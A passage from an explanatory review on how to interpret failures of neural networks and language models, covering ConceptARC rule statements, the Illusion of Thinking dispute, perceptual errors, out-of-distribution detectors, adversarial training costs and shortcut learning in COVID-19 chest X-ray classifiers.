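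In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate knowing a rule from applying it. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver must make the same change to a new grid. They asked three language models to produce the new grid and to state the rule in words. They presented the puzzles as images or as text in which a number from 0 to 9 stood for each colour.

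The researchers called a rule "intended" if it expressed the idea the puzzle's designers had in mind, "unintended" if it fitted the examples in some other way, and "incorrect" if it did not fit them. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed removing the two smallest objects and breaking ties by the number standing for their colour. This rule fitted every example but produced the wrong new grid. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 looked for the rarest numbers and chose the second smallest of them, which happened to give the right answer.

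The table shows results for models that could run Python code. The last column gives the share of all puzzles for which the model stated the intended rule, whether its grid was correct or wrong.

| Model and format | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended rule | Correct grids with an incorrect rule | Wrong grids with the intended rule | Intended rule, all puzzles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
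| o3, text | 75.6% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 9.4% | 57% |
| o3, images | 29.2% | 19.3% | 10.7% | 27.6% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 55.0% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 29.6% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, images | 6.9% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 11.2% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 60.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 5.8% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, images | 5.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 20.1% | 24% |

People, who saw images, got 73% of the grids right. About 7% of their correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, though another 19% had no rule the researchers could classify. Nobody had collected people's rules for their wrong grids.

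A model's accuracy can be a poor guide to whether it knows the intended rule. On text, o3 produced 21 percentage points more correct grids than Claude, but the two stated the intended rule equally often. Switching from text to images lowered o3's accuracy by 46 points but lowered how often it stated the intended rule by only 17. The researchers found signs of misperception, such as a wrong grid size or misplaced objects, in 49% of o3's image puzzles and 77% of Gemini's. In a version without Python, Claude's accuracy on text rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when the researchers accepted correct grids in formats they had not asked for.

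An unintended rule is not necessarily worse, since a model that receives colours as numbers has some reason to look for patterns in the numbers. People might do the same if they saw the text version. A model also may not have used the rule it stated. The rule matched the grid in more than 90% of cases, but a model could find the grid by one method and describe another. The stated rules also varied between runs. When the researchers ran each model three times on 48 test grids, its rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

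### Inferring the rule from a wrong answer

In *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) started from wrong grids and looked for programs that would produce them. They used ARC, the older and harder collection of puzzles on which ConceptARC is based. For each puzzle, they showed a language model a wrong grid and a short program that carried out the correct rule, and the model proposed changes to a few lines of the program. They ran each changed program and kept it if it reproduced the wrong grid, allowing up to two mismatched cells in larger grids.

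This worked for 49% of 7,402 human errors, after the researchers removed blank grids, copies and probable slips of the mouse. It also worked for 51% to 63% of the errors made by two language models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B. In one puzzle, the solver had to colour the odd shape out red and the others blue. The most common human error was to colour the rightmost shape red, which fits the first two examples but not the third. The researchers classified 45% of the human errors they could reproduce as mistakes of this kind, in which the solver takes the right action based on the wrong attribute.

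In 1.7% of the human errors that could be reproduced, the inferred rule fitted every example and gave a different result from the intended rule only on the test grid. Such an answer is wrong by the designers' standard, but it does not show that the person was unable to find a rule.

The wrong rules also tended to be simpler than the right ones. On puzzles with human-written programs, the programs for human errors were 19% shorter than the correct program. Programs that the same method produced for correct grids were only 5% shorter, so the method explains little of the difference. For GPT-OSS-120B, the programs for its errors were 29% shorter than those the method produced for correct grids when the model reasoned briefly, and 19% shorter when it reasoned at length. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 72% with more reasoning. The weights were the same in both cases, so many of the errors after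 brief reasoning cannot have come from something missing in the weights.

The inferred programs are plausible reconstructions, but more than one program can usually produce the same wrong grid. When LeGris and colleagues tested the method on planted errors with known programs, it recovered the exact program for about two thirds of them. Every search starts from a correct program and can't make it longer, so the method tends to represent errors as simplified or damaged versions of the right rule. It could not reproduce half of the errors, and those may have other causes.

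### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models, which write out long intermediate work before they answer, with similar ordinary models, which answer more directly. They tested both on puzzles that they could make steadily larger. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. On small puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

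*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an article in Communications of the ACM, took this as further evidence that such models can't reason reliably beyond their training distribution. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), one of whose authors credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that a model could fail the tests for reasons other than poor reasoning. Some answers were too long for the models' output limits, and the scoring program could not detect when a model had recognised such a limit. Some of the puzzles also had no solution, so any answer to them would count as a failure. The comment adds that the length of a solution is a poor measure of how hard it is to find.

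The Tower of Hanoi illustrates this last point. The same short method solves it for any number of disks, but *N* disks take at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. Suppose a model has learned the method perfectly but has a 0.1% chance of getting each move wrong. It would complete 77% of puzzles with 8 disks (255 moves), 36% with 10 disks (1,023 moves) and 2% with 12 disks (4,095 moves). Its accuracy would fall sharply as disks were added, even though its knowledge of the method stayed the same.

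Two further results seem to answer the objection about length. In *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, Dubach points out that the reasoning models began to write less as the puzzles neared the size at which the models failed, although they had room to write more. Supplying the solution method didn't help, as the models still failed at about the same size. The unused room shows that a hard cut-off can't be the whole explanation, but a model that stops early because it predicts that the answer will be too long would also leave room unused. If the models had failed because they lacked knowledge of the method, supplying it should have let them solve larger puzzles. More likely, they had trouble carrying out the method over hundreds of moves, or didn't try to. Sean Goedecke, a critic whom Dubach discusses, similarly argues that the puzzles test the ability to follow an algorithm more than the kind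 of reasoning needed for mathematics.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that these models could not reliably write out long solutions, but only weak evidence that they could not reason. Later models have also made it hard to defend the claim that there is a general limit on reasoning. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) mentions AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis. In the paper's own tests, which used short, easy questions, the smallest models made most of the slips in following simple written procedures. In 42 of 132 such cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different final answer.

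### Errors of perception

Kelly and colleagues wrote 136 groups of four similar questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked each of 18 models every question six times. A language model then judged the causes of the wrong answers and attributed 73% of them to errors in visual perception. Misjudged positions, directions or paths accounted for 31% of all wrong answers, and miscounted objects for 23%. A second language model attributed 72% of the wrong answers to visual perception.

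More reasoning helped little with the questions about vision. The researchers estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned more, this figure rose from 55.1% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% for questions about vision. Similarly, letting o3 reason longer about ConceptARC images didn't improve its accuracy, but letting it also run Python code did. One explanation is that reasoning can't recover details the model missed in the picture, while a program can measure the picture again.

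Whether a perceptual error shows missing competence depends on the competence in question. A model that detects five mugs in a picture of four may have learned to count, but its answer is still evidence against its ability to count objects in pictures. The share of failures attributed to each cause also depends on the questions and categories used. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested intuitive judgements about images and attributed 53% of 8,573 failures to perception, 41% to inferring something not directly visible and 5% to abstract reasoning.

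Kelly and colleagues concluded that the leading models rarely lack the ability to answer such questions, because the models solved at least one question in nearly every group at least once in 16 attempts. This is a low standard, since a model that guessed correctly a quarter of the time would meet it in 99% of groups. Better evidence is that when a model failed one question in a group, it usually answered the other three correctly every time, which would be surprising if it lacked a general skill that all four required.

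A narrower weakness could still cause some of these failures. In one group of four questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. The models got that question wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with 11 wrong answers for the other three combined. Something about it was evidently hard for many models, so their errors on it were not just random.

### A task in which every step is known

With large models, researchers rarely know which intermediate steps a correct answer requires, let alone whether the model carries them out. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) used small recurrent networks, which carry information from one input to the next, on a task simple enough to check every step.

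Each input is a board with weights in five slots. A low total in slot 1 turns a hidden switch off, a high total turns it on, and a medium total leaves it unchanged. The network must predict whether the total in slot 1 will be low, medium or high on the next board. The correct probabilities are ½, ¼ and ¼ when the switch is off, and ¼, ¼ and ½ when it is on. The network therefore needs to read the total in slot 1 and remember the switch's state, but it doesn't need the other four totals.

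The networks' average error was tiny, but on some specially constructed sequences their probabilities were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the absolute differences. The correct probabilities for the two switch positions also differ by 0.25, or ½(¼ + 0 + ¼), so the networks' outputs were roughly those for the wrong position. Tsiokos distinguished several possible reasons for such failures.

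A network can learn the intermediate step only in part. A simple classifier could read the total in slot 1 from the networks' signals for 97% to 98% of new boards, but the other totals for only 5% to 10%. Three networks trained in a later experiment each categorized 24,435 boards and made 473 errors between them. In 433 of these errors, the total in slot 1 was at or next to a cut-off between categories.

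A network can also compute something that its prediction doesn't use. Tsiokos trained networks to output the five totals as well as the prediction, and the networks misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. When he fed the totals into the part that makes the prediction, the errors fell to 117, 43 and 39. The form of the totals also mattered. Networks given the exact totals through a separate input for each possible value misread at most 2 boards, while those given them as numerical quantities misread between 10 and 317.

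Finally, training can destroy what a network has learned. Tsiokos started with a network that computed the totals correctly for all 1,555 sequences of weights in a slot. After one training step on the prediction alone, it was right for only 393, 5 and 518 of them in three runs. When he kept that training signal from changing the part that computes the totals, all 1,555 stayed correct.

Even in this task, Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 sequences with large errors that he examined closely. He traced 20 others to a misread board and the remaining 3 to the memory of earlier boards. The networks were very small and he ran each version only three times, so the proportions may not hold for larger models. The experiments do show that a signal researchers can read inside a network may be inexact or may not affect the network's answer, and that an ability missing after training may have been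 present earlier.

### When is it reasonable to say that knowledge is absent?

The five-step method for identifying a network's rule also helps here, but a claim of absence needs some extra controls, because there are so many other ways to fail:

1. Check that the question has one correct answer and that people can find it. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions, filters out ambiguous ones so that errors are less likely to come from misunderstanding the task.
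2. Test perception separately, for example by asking the model to copy the grid before changing it, or by giving it the same grid as text.
3. Accept any clear answer format and leave ample room. For the Tower of Hanoi, a short program that prints the moves would show knowledge of the method without thousands of chances to slip.
4. Supply the rule. If the errors disappear, the model probably had trouble finding the rule. If they continue, it probably has trouble applying it or perceiving the input.
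5. Repeat the test with more reasoning and with variants of the question, and compare the results with guessing.
6. Show that the test can detect the knowledge in a system that has it, as Vafa and colleagues did in their test for Newton's law.

Repeated failures are stronger evidence that the network lacks the knowledge if the tests have different weaknesses. If a single obstacle, such as a misread image, could have caused five failures, they may be no better evidence than one.

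## What does it cost to discard failures, and what does it cost to use them naively?

Checking every failure this way takes time, so people may discard failures or act on them before they know the cause. Buckner warned that both have drawbacks. Engineers can discard a failure by rejecting the unfamiliar input, by training the network not to use the feature that caused it, or by leaving the error out of an evaluation.

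### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector is a program that runs alongside a network and decides whether to accept its answers. To build one, engineers choose a score that should differ between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, such as the network's highest class probability. They calculate the score for familiar images and set a threshold that accepts perhaps 95% of them. If the threshold is a probability of 80% and the network's top answer for a new image has a probability of 60%, the detector rejects the image, which might then go to a person. Other detectors measure how far the signals in a late layer are from those the training images produce.

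In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues argue that detectors should look for wrong answers, not unfamiliar inputs. They brightened CIFAR-10 test photographs by increasing amounts. A network classified 93.7% of the originals correctly, but only 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% of the photographs at successive levels of brightening. It isn't obvious how much brightening makes a photograph unfamiliar, and deciding that wouldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a detector perfectly distinguishes 10,000 originals from 10,000 photographs at the first level of brightening. Rejecting all the brightened photographs would prevent 1,960 errors but discard 8,040 correct answers, and the detector would still accept the 630 originals that the network gets wrong.

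Guérin and colleagues tested this idea on 27 sets of unfamiliar images with two network designs. They simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images by using their records of which images were unfamiliar. When those images came from new classes, the network misclassified all of them, so rejecting them all made sense. The perfect detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most of these tests, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It missed even more when the unfamiliar images were distorted or adversarial.

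These percentages depend heavily on how common unfamiliar images are. If a network makes 630 errors on 10,000 familiar images and also receives 10,000 images from new classes, a perfect detector misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. With only 100 images from new classes, it misses 630 of 730, or 86%.

Discarding failures can help when engineers build the detector itself. One type of detector draws a box around the signals from each class's training images and rejects any input whose signals fall outside the boxes. Training images that the network misclassifies often produce unusual signals, which stretch the boxes. When Guérin and colleagues left these images out, the detector caught 77% of the network's errors on average, up from 75%. About 68% of the inputs it rejected were network errors in both cases.

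*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* argues that detectors built from an ordinary classifier can't reliably recognise unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether a distance score could pick out dogs. The score rated a dog as less familiar than an image from the training classes only 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The network wasn't trained to tell dogs from cats, and its signals for the two overlapped.

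A confidence score measures how sure the network is about its choice between classes, not whether the input belongs to any of them. Across 14 ImageNet networks, thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. The networks were also less certain about familiar photographs that fitted several labels. Rejecting a familiar photograph of a keyboard on a desk is a mistake if the goal is to find unfamiliar inputs, but it may be useful for finding errors, because the network could easily name the wrong object.

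Engineers have tried to improve detection of unfamiliar inputs by training networks to give low-confidence answers on a collection of unrelated images. In Li and colleagues' test, this lowered accuracy by over 10% on images of familiar classes in unfamiliar conditions. They point out that users may want a network to classify images from a new hospital correctly, not just flag them as different. Rejecting an image also discards evidence of what the network has learned, unless someone keeps the image and the answer the network would have given.

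### Training the features away

Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features, which usually makes it less accurate on ordinary images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures this loss by comparing the accuracy of robust classifiers with the published accuracy of ordinary ones. The table includes only robust networks that were matched with an ordinary network of exactly the same design. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

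| Dataset and size of attack that the robust networks should resist | Robust networks | Average loss of ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet, up to 4/255 per number | 30 | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-10, up to 8/255 per number | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-100, up to 8/255 per number | 10 | 14.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, total distance up to 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |

The change in accuracy varied widely. One robust ImageNet network was 20.5 points less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, while another was 0.4 points more accurate. Adversarial training may not explain the whole gap, because the newest robust networks date from 2024 and the ordinary ones may have had different training settings. Comparing the robust ImageNet networks with the best ordinary classifier of any design would give a loss of 17.9 points, but much of that would come from the difference in design.

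Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. The robust ImageNet networks classified 46.7% of images correctly under attack, on average. Suppose that ordinary networks get every attacked image wrong, and that a share *p* of all images comes from an attacker. The robust networks then give more correct answers overall if

46.7*p* > 8.5(1 − *p*),

which is true when *p* is above about 15%. If an error on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the threshold falls to about 2%. A network that predicts how proteins fold has no attacker to resist, so removing its predictive features could cost accuracy for little benefit.

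The loss is an inexact measure of what non-robust features are worth, because adversarial training has other effects, as Hendrycks and Gilmer's foggy images showed.

### Leaving errors out of an evaluation

An average score doesn't show which questions a system gets wrong, so someone who knows that a language model answers 80% of questions correctly still can't tell which answers to check. Hussein Mozannar and colleagues tried teaching people where a language model tended to fail, but those people did not answer questions more accurately when they later worked with the model.

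Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that this was the wrong thing to measure. A person might know that the model is bad at arithmetic but still use its answer because they can't do the sum themselves, so the researchers measured whether people could predict the model's failures. They showed 20 people 20 multiple-choice questions and asked whether they would use GPT-3.5-turbo, an older language model, for each. They then taught them about the model's strengths and weaknesses and repeated the questions.

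Eighteen of the 20 participants improved, with a large average gain of 0.88 standard deviations. On questions about global facts, the share of correct predictions rose from 13% to 87%. But it fell in four subjects, including moral scenarios, where it dropped from 64% to 12%. In those subjects, participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions that the descriptions did not clearly fit.

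The experiment had no untaught group, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends, although those without graduate training in computer science improved more. The results suggest that a list of errors can help people decide when to rely on a model, but that a vague description can make their judgement worse.

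### Mistaking a hospital's markers for a disease

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many researchers reported that networks could detect the disease accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in much the same way to find out what the networks learned. Their first dataset had 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, taken from publications and websites, and 112,120 X-rays of patients without it, taken from one American hospital. In the second, all the X-rays came from the same region of Spain, but those of patients without COVID-19 came from a single hospital and the others from several.

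In both collections, any consistent difference between the two sources therefore correlated with the diagnosis. Janizek explains in a 2021 article from the University of Washington's Allen School that this lets a network learn to recognise datasets instead of disease.

DeGrave and colleagues measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The average AUC was above 0.99 on held-out images from the training collection but between 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other collection, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

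The researchers also tested two explanations other than shortcuts. To check whether the networks were too complex, they tried simpler models, which showed the same gap. The laboratory tests behind some of the labels might also have detected infections that were invisible on an X-ray, but the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

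To find the shortcuts, DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects the network's answer. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. The researchers then tested these letters by swapping them between images. Adding the letter from a COVID-positive image to one negative image raised the network's estimated probability of disease from about one in a million to about 50%. Only 4 of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the estimate from about 0.001% to 0.8%.

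If the researchers had discarded the outside images as unfamiliar, they would have had a nearly perfect score and much less reason to look for markers. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that test sets often share such cues with the training data. The score could be misleading even at the American hospital, whose images were all in the negative class. A network that relied on that hospital's markers would probably miss a patient there who had COVID-19.

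DeGrave warns in the Allen School article that a shortcut can lead doctors at a new hospital to the wrong diagnosis and treatment. Even a cue that does predict the disease can mislead them. A network might infer from an X-ray that a patient is old and therefore more likely to have COVID-19. A doctor who had already considered the patient's age, and assumed the network's result came from signs in the lungs, would count age twice. DeGrave thought these networks were rarely or never used clinically, so these harms were mainly potential.

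Testing at an outside hospital doesn't expose every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front to back, in images from outside hospitals. If either is linked to COVID-19 in both the training data and the outside hospital's data, a network can use it and still pass the test. They concluded that only a minority of their networks' performance came from signs of the disease, although they did not measure that share directly.

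Later work supports their concern about the data. *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays* tested published models on images from several hospitals, and the results contradicted many earlier reports of AUCs above 0.90. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, a widely available collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had assembled, though those three could still contain other shortcuts. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every hospital in a study contribute images from patients with and without the disease.

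*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) suggests that annotations may also affect vision transformers. In one transformer, an attention head (a separate attention calculation within a layer) drew much more on the corners of the image than on the lungs in 62% of 200 chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection and 79% of 200 images from another collection. Two other transformers had heads that did so in 88% and 80% of the COVID-19 images.

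This is weaker evidence of a shortcut than the swapped markers, because vision transformers can also attend strongly to empty background, as the research on registers showed. Erasing the annotations would show whether the head still attends to the corners and whether the diagnosis changes.

### Generalising from one striking error

A single error can show that a network is capable of a certain mistake, but not how often it makes it. Suppose a language model gets either 4% or 40% of some kind of problem wrong. An error on one problem chosen in advance favours the higher rate by 10 to 1. But if someone tries 100 problems and shares only the worst answer, we learn almost nothing about the rate from an error, because even a model with the 4% rate would make at least one error in 98% of such sets.

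Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the model's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right answers on questions that fit the pattern. If a model gets 30 of 90 fractions problems wrong and makes 300 errors in total, the pattern "fractions" has coverage of 10% and an error ratio of 30/60, or 0.5.

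They applied these measures to 4,900 school mathematics problems, sorted by the skill each problem required. For the language model GPT-4o, only one skill had an error ratio of at least 0.5, and it covered 11.2% of the errors. Treating this weakness as the explanation for the model's mistakes would leave almost nine tenths of them unexplained.

Looking at too few cases can also hide failures. Janizek says in the Allen School article that a network may seem to work well on a handful of X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when people look at many.

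### Taking a repaired score for a repaired rule

Engineers often respond to a failure by adding similar examples to the training data. The network then scores better on those examples, but it may have learned to handle only their particular features, as KataGo probably did with rings. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they gave a classifier an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. They trained it to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It learned to put bottles and cans in the extra class too, but it could not accurately sort hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to porcupines.

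*MIMM-X* (2025) describes a stricter test for medical images. The researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, using images selected so that the condition was linked to the patient's sex and age. They then reversed those links in a test set, where a network that relied on these shortcuts should do badly. All but one of the methods they compared with their own scored close to 50%, the level of guessing. The exception was rebalancing the training data so that sex and age no longer predicted the condition.

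Reversing a cue works only if researchers know which cue to reverse. When they don't, they can set aside whole types of failure before retraining and test the network on those afterwards. For example, they could retrain a network on X-rays with swapped letters, then test it on images with added arrows. If it did better on these than before, that would suggest it now relied less on annotations in general, whereas improvement on new images with swapped letters might mean only that it now ignored letters.

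### Evidence for keeping or removing a pattern

Whether a pattern is worth keeping depends on the purpose, as with the Gibbs overshoot. The table's example is the letters on a chest X-ray.

| Purpose | Evidence needed before keeping or using a pattern | Evidence needed before removing or discarding it | Letters on a chest X-ray |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diagnosing the model | The pattern recurs on new inputs, and editing the suspected cue changes the answer more than control edits do. | Wrong labels or a fault in the test explain the failures. | Keep the failures, because they help to show what the network uses. |
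| Prediction | The pattern predicts correctly on new data from every source where people will use it. | Accuracy on those sources stays the same or improves without it. | Use them only if new images will come from the same mix of sources, with the same link to the disease. |
| Scientific explanation | The pattern remains when the equipment and type of network change, and it responds to changes in the thing under study. | Another method captures the same signal without the pattern, or the pattern follows the equipment and not the thing under study. | Exclude them from explanations of the disease, because they come from the hospital's labelling. |
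| Deployment | The system works at outside sites and when known cues point the wrong way, and the remaining errors are acceptable for its use. | The benefit outweighs the measured loss of accuracy, and the repair also works on types of failure left out of retraining. | Remove the network's dependence on them, then test it with swapped letters and at new hospitals. |
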